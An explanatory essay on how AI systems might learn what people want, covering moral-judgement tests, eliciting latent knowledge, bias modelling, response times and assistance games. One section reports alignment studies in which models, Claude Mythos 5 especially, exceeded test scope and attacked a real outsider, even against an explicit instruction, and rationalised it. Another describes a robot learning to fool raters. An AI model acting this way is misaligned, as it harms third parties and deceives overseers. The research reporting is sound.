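The models' average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, although this rests on only four averages, one for each thing the doctor might do. People thought a doctor who spoke up was more dutiful but no more eager to help, and somewhat more likely to want to hurt a colleague. Every model rated the same doctor as more helpful, and none raised its rating of malice as much as people did. The models' and people's verdicts agree in this story, but they might not if the doctor had an obvious grudge. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

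Details that should make no difference can change models' answers too. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, shifted models' judgements by more than 30% by adding irrelevant emotional pictures or stories. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that most models leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice reversed when the question was put the other way round. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

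People are also sensitive to wording, and a randomly chosen person would probably differ from the average person in many of these tests, so the models do fairly well by Barnett's standard. The results are more worrying for anyone who plans to search for the options a model rates highest, because the search could exploit each of these weaknesses, for instance by wording a bad plan so that it gets a better rating.

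### Why text contains what behaviour lacks

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any set of wants fits a person's behaviour, and writing is a kind of behaviour. A model trained on writing can still tell wants from mistakes, because people constantly label their own and each other's actions. They call an evening wasted, apologise for something they said, or explain that they meant to take the other turning. A usage log records only that the woman scrolled for two hours. If she writes that she wasted two hours on her phone again, any competent reader knows that she counts it as a lapse.

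Suppose a woman who fits Model B, and so would rather sleep, complains about her scrolling on 60% of the mornings after, while a woman who fits Model A complains on 10%. If the two models start out equally probable, they stay that way however many nights the usage log covers. But one complaint raises the probability of Model B to 86%, and a second, independent complaint raises it to 97%.

The conclusion depends on the 60% and 10% figures, which come from the assumption that people who complain about a habit usually want to break it. If the woman's planner made her complain about whatever she enjoyed, the same remarks would be evidence for Model A. But writers and readers share this assumption, and a model needs it to predict text well. When a man in a novel says he should never have posted the letter, the next chapter is more likely to show him trying to get it back than posting another.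 By learning to predict such things, a language model learns the normative assumptions people use to understand one another, without anyone having to write them down.

This is evidence against Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, in which wants and biases are so entangled that labelled examples don't generalise. Such examples evidently do generalise in everyday cases. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the extra assumptions still come from people, who have put them into the text.

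However, a system that can predict how people use the word "mistake" need not use it in any particular way itself. A language model can continue a public health leaflet, a cigarette advertisement or a smoker's diary, and these texts would differ on whether smoking is a mistake. Developers choose one voice when they train the model to be an assistant, but this training can add distortions. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without it and concluded that it had probably caused the models' biases towards inaction and towards answering "no".

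Text can also blur distinctions that people make easily. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used sentences for which people's moral ratings were almost uncorrelated with economic value (0.05). In six language models, ratings of economic value rose with moral ratings, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. This may be partly because English uses "good" for both kind acts and bargains. On a related set of sentences, three models' moral ratings matched people's with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, so a test of moral ratings alone would have missed the problem.

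### When people cannot judge the outcome

What people say is a guide only to things they can judge. Suppose short nights slow the woman's reactions, but she is used to them and feels fine. She will say they do her no harm, and a system that predicts her answers perfectly will predict this one. Its world model may also contain everything medical research has found about sleep, but the system doesn't use that knowledge when asked what she would say.

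The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, treated this as the central problem of its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the source of the tampered-camera example. In the report, a developer uses questions that people have already answered to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions about what the system's prediction model contains. This training might produce what ARC calls a direct translator, which looks up what the prediction model contains and puts it into words. It might instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person looking at the same pictures would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers where people can see the truth for themselves, but they differ where the pictures mislead people, which is where a reporter is needed.

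More questions of the same kind cannot separate the simulator from the translator, and mistakes in the data favour the simulator. If people answer 10,000 training questions and get 100 of them wrong, the simulator matches all 10,000 answers and the translator only 9,900. A developer who kept the reporter that matched more answers would keep the simulator. ARC considered favouring simpler reporters, but the translator may be very complicated if the prediction model represents the world in ways unfamiliar to us. The simulator mainly needs a good model of what people believe. A system that predicts people well already has one, so better prediction of people may even make the simulator easier to learn.

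### Pointing at a concept

In 2020 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described a related difficulty he called the pointers problem. People care about the world as they understand it, and much of what they care about is not directly observable. A mother wants her son to be happy, and a false message saying that he is would not give her what she wants. His happiness is a variable in her model of the world, and she infers its value from how he sounds and what he tells her. To give an AI system her aim, a developer has to find whatever corresponds to that variable in the system's world model.

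The system may contain nothing that corresponds to "happiness". It could in principle predict the son's every word from the activity of his nerve cells without grouping any of that activity under such a concept. Or it may contain several candidates that have coincided in every situation so far, such as the son being happy, seeming happy to his mother, and telling her that he is.

Language models clearly have some representation of happiness, so the first possibility looks less likely than it did in 2020. Training might still select the wrong one of several similar candidates. A participant in the debate about GPT-4 argued that a better world model doesn't help with this, because it makes everything easier to point to, including the wrong things. Suppose that training favours aims that take fewer bits to specify, and that each extra bit halves an aim's chances. If "what people want" takes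 30 bits and "what people will approve of" takes 20, training is about a thousand times as likely to produce the second. A better world model that cut both by 15 bits would leave that ratio unchanged. Nobody has measured such numbers in a real system, and the right aim might be the one that takes fewer bits.

If developers could read a system's world model, they could find the concept they wanted and make it the system's aim, instead of leaving the choice of aim to training. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, hope to make this possible. One argument that it can be done is that many parts of a system have to use its world model, so the model should store information in a consistent form that people can learn to decode. Another is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some ways of summarising the world are so efficient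 that people and machines will both arrive at them. If "tree" and "happy" are among these, the world model should contain them.

The evidence so far is mixed. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it answered questions about the Eiffel Tower as if the tower stood in Rome. But after such edits, the model doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome, which suggests that its information about Rome isn't stored in one place.

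Even if developers could read a world model, they would still have to infer what a person wants from it. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from 2022, starts with a world model trained only to predict. The developer finds the part that represents a particular person, extracts her policy and infers her reward function from it. Many reward functions fit the same policy, so the proposal assumes that her wants are fairly simple and that she is good at getting what she wants. It measures her skill by how rarely a randomly chosen policy would do better. This counts heavily against a reward function that reverses her wants, because almost any random policy would score higher on it than hers.

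The same rule can go wrong for the woman with the phone. She scrolls on 70% of nights. Suppose a random policy is equally likely to have her scroll on any percentage of nights. If she wants to scroll, as in Model A, 30% of random policies do better than she does. If she wants to sleep, as in Model B, 70% do. The rule therefore favours Model A even if Model B is true, unless her other behaviour, such as setting a limit on the app, outweighs the scrolling. The researchers behind the proposal acknowledge that people may be bad at achieving the wants they would endorse, though they think this less likely. They also did not know how to locate a person inside a neural network, and they warned that a search for one might find thermometers, chess programs or evolution instead.

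### Experiments on drawing out what a model knows

Other researchers have tried to draw out a model's knowledge through training, without examining its internals. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a capable model could learn from a supervisor that knows less than it does. They used a small model in place of a human supervisor. It learned a task imperfectly and labelled new examples, and the researchers trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model could reach 90% with correct labels, a score of 75% with the supervisor's labels means it has recovered half the gap.

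On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80% when the training encouraged it to answer confidently even where it contradicted the supervisor. So GPT-4 did not merely copy its supervisor's errors.

Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, recovering 10% would mean a score of 63%. Of the paper's tasks, this one comes closest to finding out what people want. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors may be harder to escape than a small model's, because a model that has read so much human writing can easily learn to imitate those errors. It would then be learning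 ARC's human simulator. The models tested are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the warning still applies.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training a model without a supervisor. The method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. For example, it would not mark two different answers to the same sum as correct. On tests of maths and of common misconceptions, it worked about as well as training on the correct labels. For judging which answers were more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from crowd workers. The result on misconceptions is mildly encouraging, since a simulator of the average person would have endorsed some of them. But people have also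 written a great deal to correct those misconceptions, so the correct answers were already in the training text.

The method brings out only concepts already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing. Many real preferences are this particular. A model may represent kindness clearly without representing what this woman would want done about her phone. Coherence also can't determine which concept to use when several fit, because "what people say is good for them" can be just as consistent as "what is good for them".

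### Knowing and acting

A model may also give the right answer when asked and fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on short stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps that are mouldy inside and walks to the till. Leading models correctly answered over 95% of questions about what the character knew, but did much worse when asked what she would do next, such as pay for the crisps or report the mould. Several, including GPT-5, scored at least 30% lower on these questions, although one reasoning model reached 84%. Newer models may have closed this gap, and the test only compares a model's answers to different questions about the same story.

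A gap between answers and actions appeared in cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software maintainer unconnected to the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

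During the test, the model described the maintainer in its reasoning as part of the exercise, so it might have been mistaken about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the episode in simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either asked the model about the target or let it continue the task. After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it was left to continue the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in three of 25 runs when the summary included an explicit instruction not to.

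Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The models' written reasoning partly explains this. Depending on the model, they considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, so the question that produced the right answer often never came up. When asked about the maintainer, Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than any other model for thinking that this person was simulated. The researchers found no clearly invalid reasons, from any model, for thinking that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that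 it was caused by training that favours completing tasks, though they had little information about that training.

They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 seems unlikely to know so much more about what harms people, so something other than knowledge probably explains most of the difference. Better alignment training may be part of it. But Anthropic's newer models also recognised more often that researchers were testing their alignment, and they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

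All of these scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, and models may act on their answers more reliably in other work. The findings don't contradict Barnett, because he never claimed that a model which identifies human values will pursue them. But they show that questioning a model about its values can be a poor way to predict what it will do. Given enough evidence, Mythos 5 would usually have answered a question about the attack correctly, but the person asking would have had no warning that the model was about to go ahead with it.

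## What has to be added to behaviour

Even a system that always acted on its knowledge of what people want could not get that knowledge from a record of behaviour alone. Watching the same person in several environments helps only if the observer already knows how she turns wants into choices. Researchers have therefore looked for assumptions they can defend and for data beyond the choices.

### Assuming particular biases

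An observer who knows how people tend to go wrong can allow for those errors when inferring what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for two kinds of error. Their simulated person may hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. She may also discount hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how strongly she favours the present. A naive discounter expects to stick to her plans, while a sophisticated one foresees that she will be tempted and plans around it.

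Suppose a donut is worth 10 to Alice, lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 25, and k is 1. The nearest donut shop is two steps away. The café is five steps away in another direction, and the route passes a second branch of the donut shop after three steps. At the start, the nearest donut is worth 10/3 = 3.3 to her and the café 25/6 = 4.2, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, a donut is worth the full 10 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 25/3 = 8.3, so she goes in and buys a donut.

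A perfectly rational person would never take this route, because anyone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer donut shop. An observer who knows about the bias can infer Alice's preference from her route. If the café were worth less than 20 to her, she would have gone straight to the nearer shop, and if it were worth more than 30, she would have walked past the second. She therefore prefers the café, even though she ended up with a donut.

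In practice the observer doesn't know k, whether the person is naive, or what she believes. Evans and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of many combinations of these unknowns with different preferences. In one test, the person bought donuts twice and on a third occasion took a long detour around the donut shop to reach the café. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A model without the bias assigned her a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise.

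The researchers compared the model's inferences with people's. A group of 120 people who had seen evidence that the walker liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both the donut purchase and the detour. Another 71 people, who had no such evidence, wrote their own explanations. Their three most likely explanations for each route matched the model's, and both rankings put temptation below simpler explanations, such as not knowing about the nearer donut shop. In the test with three occasions, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but the sample is too small to distinguish 54% from an even split.

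Comparing the model with people also shows only that both rest on the same assumptions. Evans and colleagues recognise this and call for another standard. In their model, the undiscounted value of lunch counts as what Alice wants, and the extra pull of the nearby donut counts as a bias. Most people would probably agree, but that is a normative assumption, and Alice's route doesn't support it over the view that the extra pull is part of what she wants.

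### Learning the biases

The method also needs the right list of biases. A graduate student might start a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finish late after several sleepless nights. She has underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) jokes that an AI system might then delete her draft to give her the pleasure of writing it again.

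They tried to learn the biases from data instead. Their planner was a neural network that took in a maze and a reward function and predicted what a person would do. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar mazes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies under that assumption, so the researchers added one of two others. In one version, they supplied the person's true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 mazes, trained the planner on those, and then used it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the other, they supplied no rewards but assumed that the person was nearly rational. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

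The tests used 12 simulated people. One was perfectly rational, five had different biases, and the other six were copies of these with random noise added. The table gives averages over all 12. The first column shows how often the observer correctly predicted their moves after the walls had changed, and the second shows the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn for them by pursuing the inferred rewards.

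| How the observer models the person | Moves predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 60% | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, starting near rationality | 61% | 86.4% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 59% | 79.7% |
| Assumes perfect rationality | 59% | 67.0% |
| Learns the planner with no extra assumption | 69% | 2.6% |

The observer with no extra assumption predicted each of the 12 people best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It earned the same 2.6% for each person, which suggests that its estimates had little to do with what they wanted. This is unusually direct evidence that an observer can predict people well without knowing what they want, though it comes from simulations.

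Both extra assumptions helped, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall, because a neural network plans only approximately. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward and the best learning method 86.9%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their own figures are more favourable to learning than that conclusion suggests. For the six simulated people without noise, the exact algorithm averaged 96% and learning from known rewards 87%. For the six with noise, the exact algorithm averaged 48% and learning 92%. An exact algorithm that allowed for noise might have done well on both groups, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better.

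It is also hard to find people whose rewards are known. Filan, who interviewed Shah about the work for a podcast, suggested paying participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who follows the standard theory of choice under risk. The Allais paradox shows that many people don't follow it. The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is also doubtful, as Shah and colleagues admit. For example, someone may be overconfident about deadlines but timid about money.

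Psychology offers a compromise between fixing the biases in advance and learning them from scratch. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a study of choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. Given all the data, an unrestricted neural network predicted the choices better than any existing psychological theory. A model that combined the classic theories did equally well and needed far less data to reach high accuracy. Such a model can have one part for how much a person values money and another for how she distorts probabilities. An observer can then ask whether the distortion is a mistake, which is impossible with a network that only outputs choices, but still needs information from outside the model to answer.

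### Timing the choices

Someone who takes a long time to choose between two films probably doesn't care much which one she sees. Experiments have found that people decide more slowly when the options are close, in many kinds of decision, from judging which of two numbers is larger to choosing between gambles. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this pattern to infer things about people's preferences that their choices alone don't reveal.

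The gap arises because a person can choose one thing most of the time and still value the other more on average. Suppose that scrolling on her phone feels better to someone than sleep by 1 unit on 70 nights out of 100, and sleep feels better by 3 units on the other 30. She scrolls on 70% of nights, but on average sleep is ahead by (30 × 3 − 70 × 1)/100 = 0.2 units. Noisy rationality excludes this case by assuming that the noise is symmetric, which nobody can check from choices alone.

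The observer can check this by timing her choices, assuming that she decides faster when she feels a larger difference between the options at the moment of choice. In the example, she would choose sleep quickly and the phone slowly, a sign that her few choices of sleep reflect strong feelings. If she instead chose the phone quickly and sleep slowly, her feelings in favour of sleep would be both rarer and weaker than those for the phone, so she would have to favour the phone on average.

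Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If, within every possible time limit, she has chosen the phone at least as often as sleep, then its average value to her is at least as high as that of sleep, whatever the shape of the noise. If she has chosen the phone less often within some limits and sleep less often within others, the theorem doesn't establish which she values more. The observer needs to know that decision time falls as the difference in value grows, but not how quickly.

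With stronger assumptions, we can infer more from response times. Suppose the noise is symmetric, and a person picks tea over coffee slowly but tea over juice quickly. Then the difference in how much she values tea and coffee must be smaller than the difference for tea and juice, so she prefers coffee to juice, even though nobody has offered her that choice.

Developers could use the same idea to train reward models. When annotators split 70% to 30% over two answers, slow choices would suggest that they all share a slight preference, while fast choices would suggest that two groups strongly disagree. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses decision times to learn reward models from fewer comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must adapt to a new person from a few examples. It proves that choices alone aren't always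 enough for this, but that choices and response times together are. The proof assumes that people accumulate evidence until it reaches a fixed threshold, and that they decide faster when their preference is stronger.

People are also slow for other reasons. An annotator takes longer when an answer is long or her phone rings. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their rule still holds when the timings contain extra noise, provided the noise is independent and doesn't systematically reverse the link between strength of feeling and speed.

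More fundamentally, response times measure only how the options feel at the moment of choice. In Model B, temptation makes the phone feel better, so it speeds up the decision to scroll just as real enjoyment does in Model A. The two models imply the same net pull towards the phone and therefore the same response times. Timing her choices can correct for odd patterns of noise, but it can't show that a strong and consistent pull is a mistake.

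### Deciding which choices count

Economists who advise on policy face this problem when people choose differently in different settings. One response is to stop looking for hidden preferences and work only with the choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that an adviser rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Where the person's choices conflict, the adviser should accept that they give no clear guidance.

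This approach never overrules anyone, but it can leave much undecided. If the woman with the phone sets a limit at noon and scrolls past it at midnight, it doesn't rank sleep against scrolling. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest ignoring "suspect" choices, meaning those in which the person misunderstood her options because she failed to notice, remember or foresee something. For example, many American visitors to Britain check for traffic only on their left and step in front of cars coming from the right, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. On this account, a mistake is a suspect choice that the person's other choices contradict.

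Evidence that a choice is suspect has to come from something other than choices. A short quiz might show that a customer had misread a contract. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel rely on neuroscience, arguing that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when the user sees cues associated with the drug. An adviser should then disregard choices made near those cues and look at what the person chooses in other situations, for example when she commits in advance to treatment.

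If scrolling worked in the same way, the adviser could set aside the midnight choices and favour sleep. Without evidence that it does, the choices alone don't show which of them to trust. Some people would argue that she thinks more clearly at noon. Others would reply that at noon she has forgotten how good it feels to have an hour to herself. Asking her which choice should count doesn't help, because she has to answer at some particular time, and an answer given at noon is another noon choice.

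The adviser also cannot work out what the woman wants by counting the situations in which she makes each choice. She scrolls on most nights, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that a person may understand her options best in a rare situation. And the number of situations is arbitrary, since an experimenter can always invent more.

### When there may be no preference to find

Setting aside bad choices makes most sense if good ones would reveal a consistent set of preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that such preferences always exist. They accuse behavioural economists of imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's faulty psychology. Nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks, or why its preferences should be consistent.

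Their evidence includes a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and the median student valued the mug at $3.12. Others received the mug as a gift and then said what price they would sell it back for. Their median was $7.12. Both groups faced the same options, since each student would leave with either the mug or the money. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another study, office workers chose a snack to receive at a particular time a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

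One explanation is that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks about them. A perfect predictor of the mug experiment would correctly predict $3.12 for one question and $7.12 for the other, but there might be no further fact about what the mug was really worth to the students. This obstacle differs from the earlier ones, in which the person has a definite want that the observer can't identify.

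Asking what a person would choose if she reasoned perfectly may not reveal a true preference, because her choice could still depend on how the options are displayed. Infante and colleagues discuss Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, attention and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can pick the one displayed more prominently, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

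Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that the idea needs only a standard of structural rationality, not an inner agent. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reaches them. This answers the complaint about psychology, but the standard doesn't determine which of two conflicting attitudes should change. A student could make her valuations of the mug consistent by changing either one.

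The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who never claimed to rank every option. If Joe's choice between cake and fruit still depends on the display after they have removed every suspect choice, they leave the two unranked. The evidence also comes mainly from small matters on which people have no firm views. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. A customer who picks the more expensive of two companies selling identical electricity has almost certainly misread the tariffs. Most people's wish to keep their eyesight is unlikely to depend on the time of day. The hard cases lie in between, and they probably include many decisions for which people would want an assistant's help, such as how to divide their time between work and family.

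### Modelling what evaluators believe

People can have clear preferences and still give misleading feedback if they are wrong about what they are judging. In an early experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people rate videos of it. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and people who thought it had grasped the ball gave it a good rating, so the robot learned to hover.

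Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating an evaluator's rating as a judgement of what she believed had happened. If she thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only hovering, her approval shows that she values grasping and is no evidence that she values hovering.

In their mathematical version, an evaluator cares about certain features of what the system does, and her rating is the sum of the values of the features she believes are present. Suppose she cares whether the robot grasps the ball and whether it scratches the table. She gives a video 5 points if she believes the robot grasped the ball without scratching the table, and 2 points if she believes it grasped the ball and scratched the table. Grasping is therefore worth 5 points to her and a scratch −3. The developer can then score any outcome correctly, even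 when the video hides a scratch.

This fails if no video ever makes her think about scratches, because any value for a scratch would then fit her ratings. A robot that scratched the table out of sight might be doing something she hates. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur can be written as a weighted sum of combinations she believed in across the videos. This holds even if she was wrong about every video, as long as the developer knows what she believed.

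The hard part is knowing what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify her beliefs exactly, or even list the features she cares about. They show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if her feedback still leaves no ambiguity within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not yet tested this.

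Better prediction of people would help here. The Alignment Research Center worried that a system with a good model of human beliefs would use it to tell people what they expect to hear. Lang and Forré propose that developers use the same kind of model to find where people have been fooled. This solves only part of the problem, because it assumes that ratings faithfully express what the evaluator wants once the developer has corrected for false beliefs. If an evaluator knows exactly what a chatbot said and likes it because it flatters her, the correction would leave her rating unchanged.

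### Asking for less

All these methods try to find out what someone wants in general. Filan told Shah that he would rather have a system that does one well-defined job than one that watches his life through a camera and tries to improve it. A system with a narrow goal, such as routing a delivery or proving a theorem, needs to know only a small part of what a person values, and she can usually check whether it achieved the goal.

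Shah didn't think the difference was so large. A job like designing a good city is vague enough to bring most of the problem back. The planner would have to know what the residents value, read about earlier cities, survey the people who will live there, and check each stage of the plan with whoever commissioned it. By then Shah had lost confidence in his earlier approach, and said he wouldn't bet on learned biases mattering for the alignment of very advanced AI.

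A system that follows instructions doesn't have to infer a person's goals from her habits, because she decides what to ask for. But every instruction leaves things out. Someone who asks for the fastest route to the airport doesn't mention that she also wants to get there safely. Current language models usually fill such gaps sensibly because they have learned people's unstated assumptions from text. The gaps become more dangerous as tasks become larger and less familiar. People also sometimes ask for things they later regret.

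Shah preferred an assistant that remains unsure what the person wants and keeps asking. Researchers study a formal version of this called an assistance game. The person and the machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because the person's reactions are evidence of what it is supposed to achieve.

Suppose an assistant thinks Models A and B are equally likely and is deciding whether to lock the woman's phone at bedtime. Locking it would prevent her from scrolling, which she otherwise does on 70% of nights. On average, she loses 0.7 × 0.847 = 0.59 a night from this if Model A is true and gains 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 if Model B is true. If the assistant had to decide at once, it would lock the phone, for an expected gain of about 0.05. If it could first ask her and get a reliable answer, it would lock the phone only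 under Model B, and the expected gain would be 0.35. Asking therefore adds about 0.30 a night, so the assistant should ask unless the question would annoy her by more than that.

This avoids the worst consequences of a wrong guess without requiring anyone to solve the inference problem first. But the assistant still needs a model of how her answers relate to what she wants. If she would say "I'd rather sleep" under either model because she would be embarrassed to defend her scrolling, her answer gives no evidence about which model is correct. An assistant that wrongly believed her answers were reliable would lock the phone, become certain that it was right, and stop asking.
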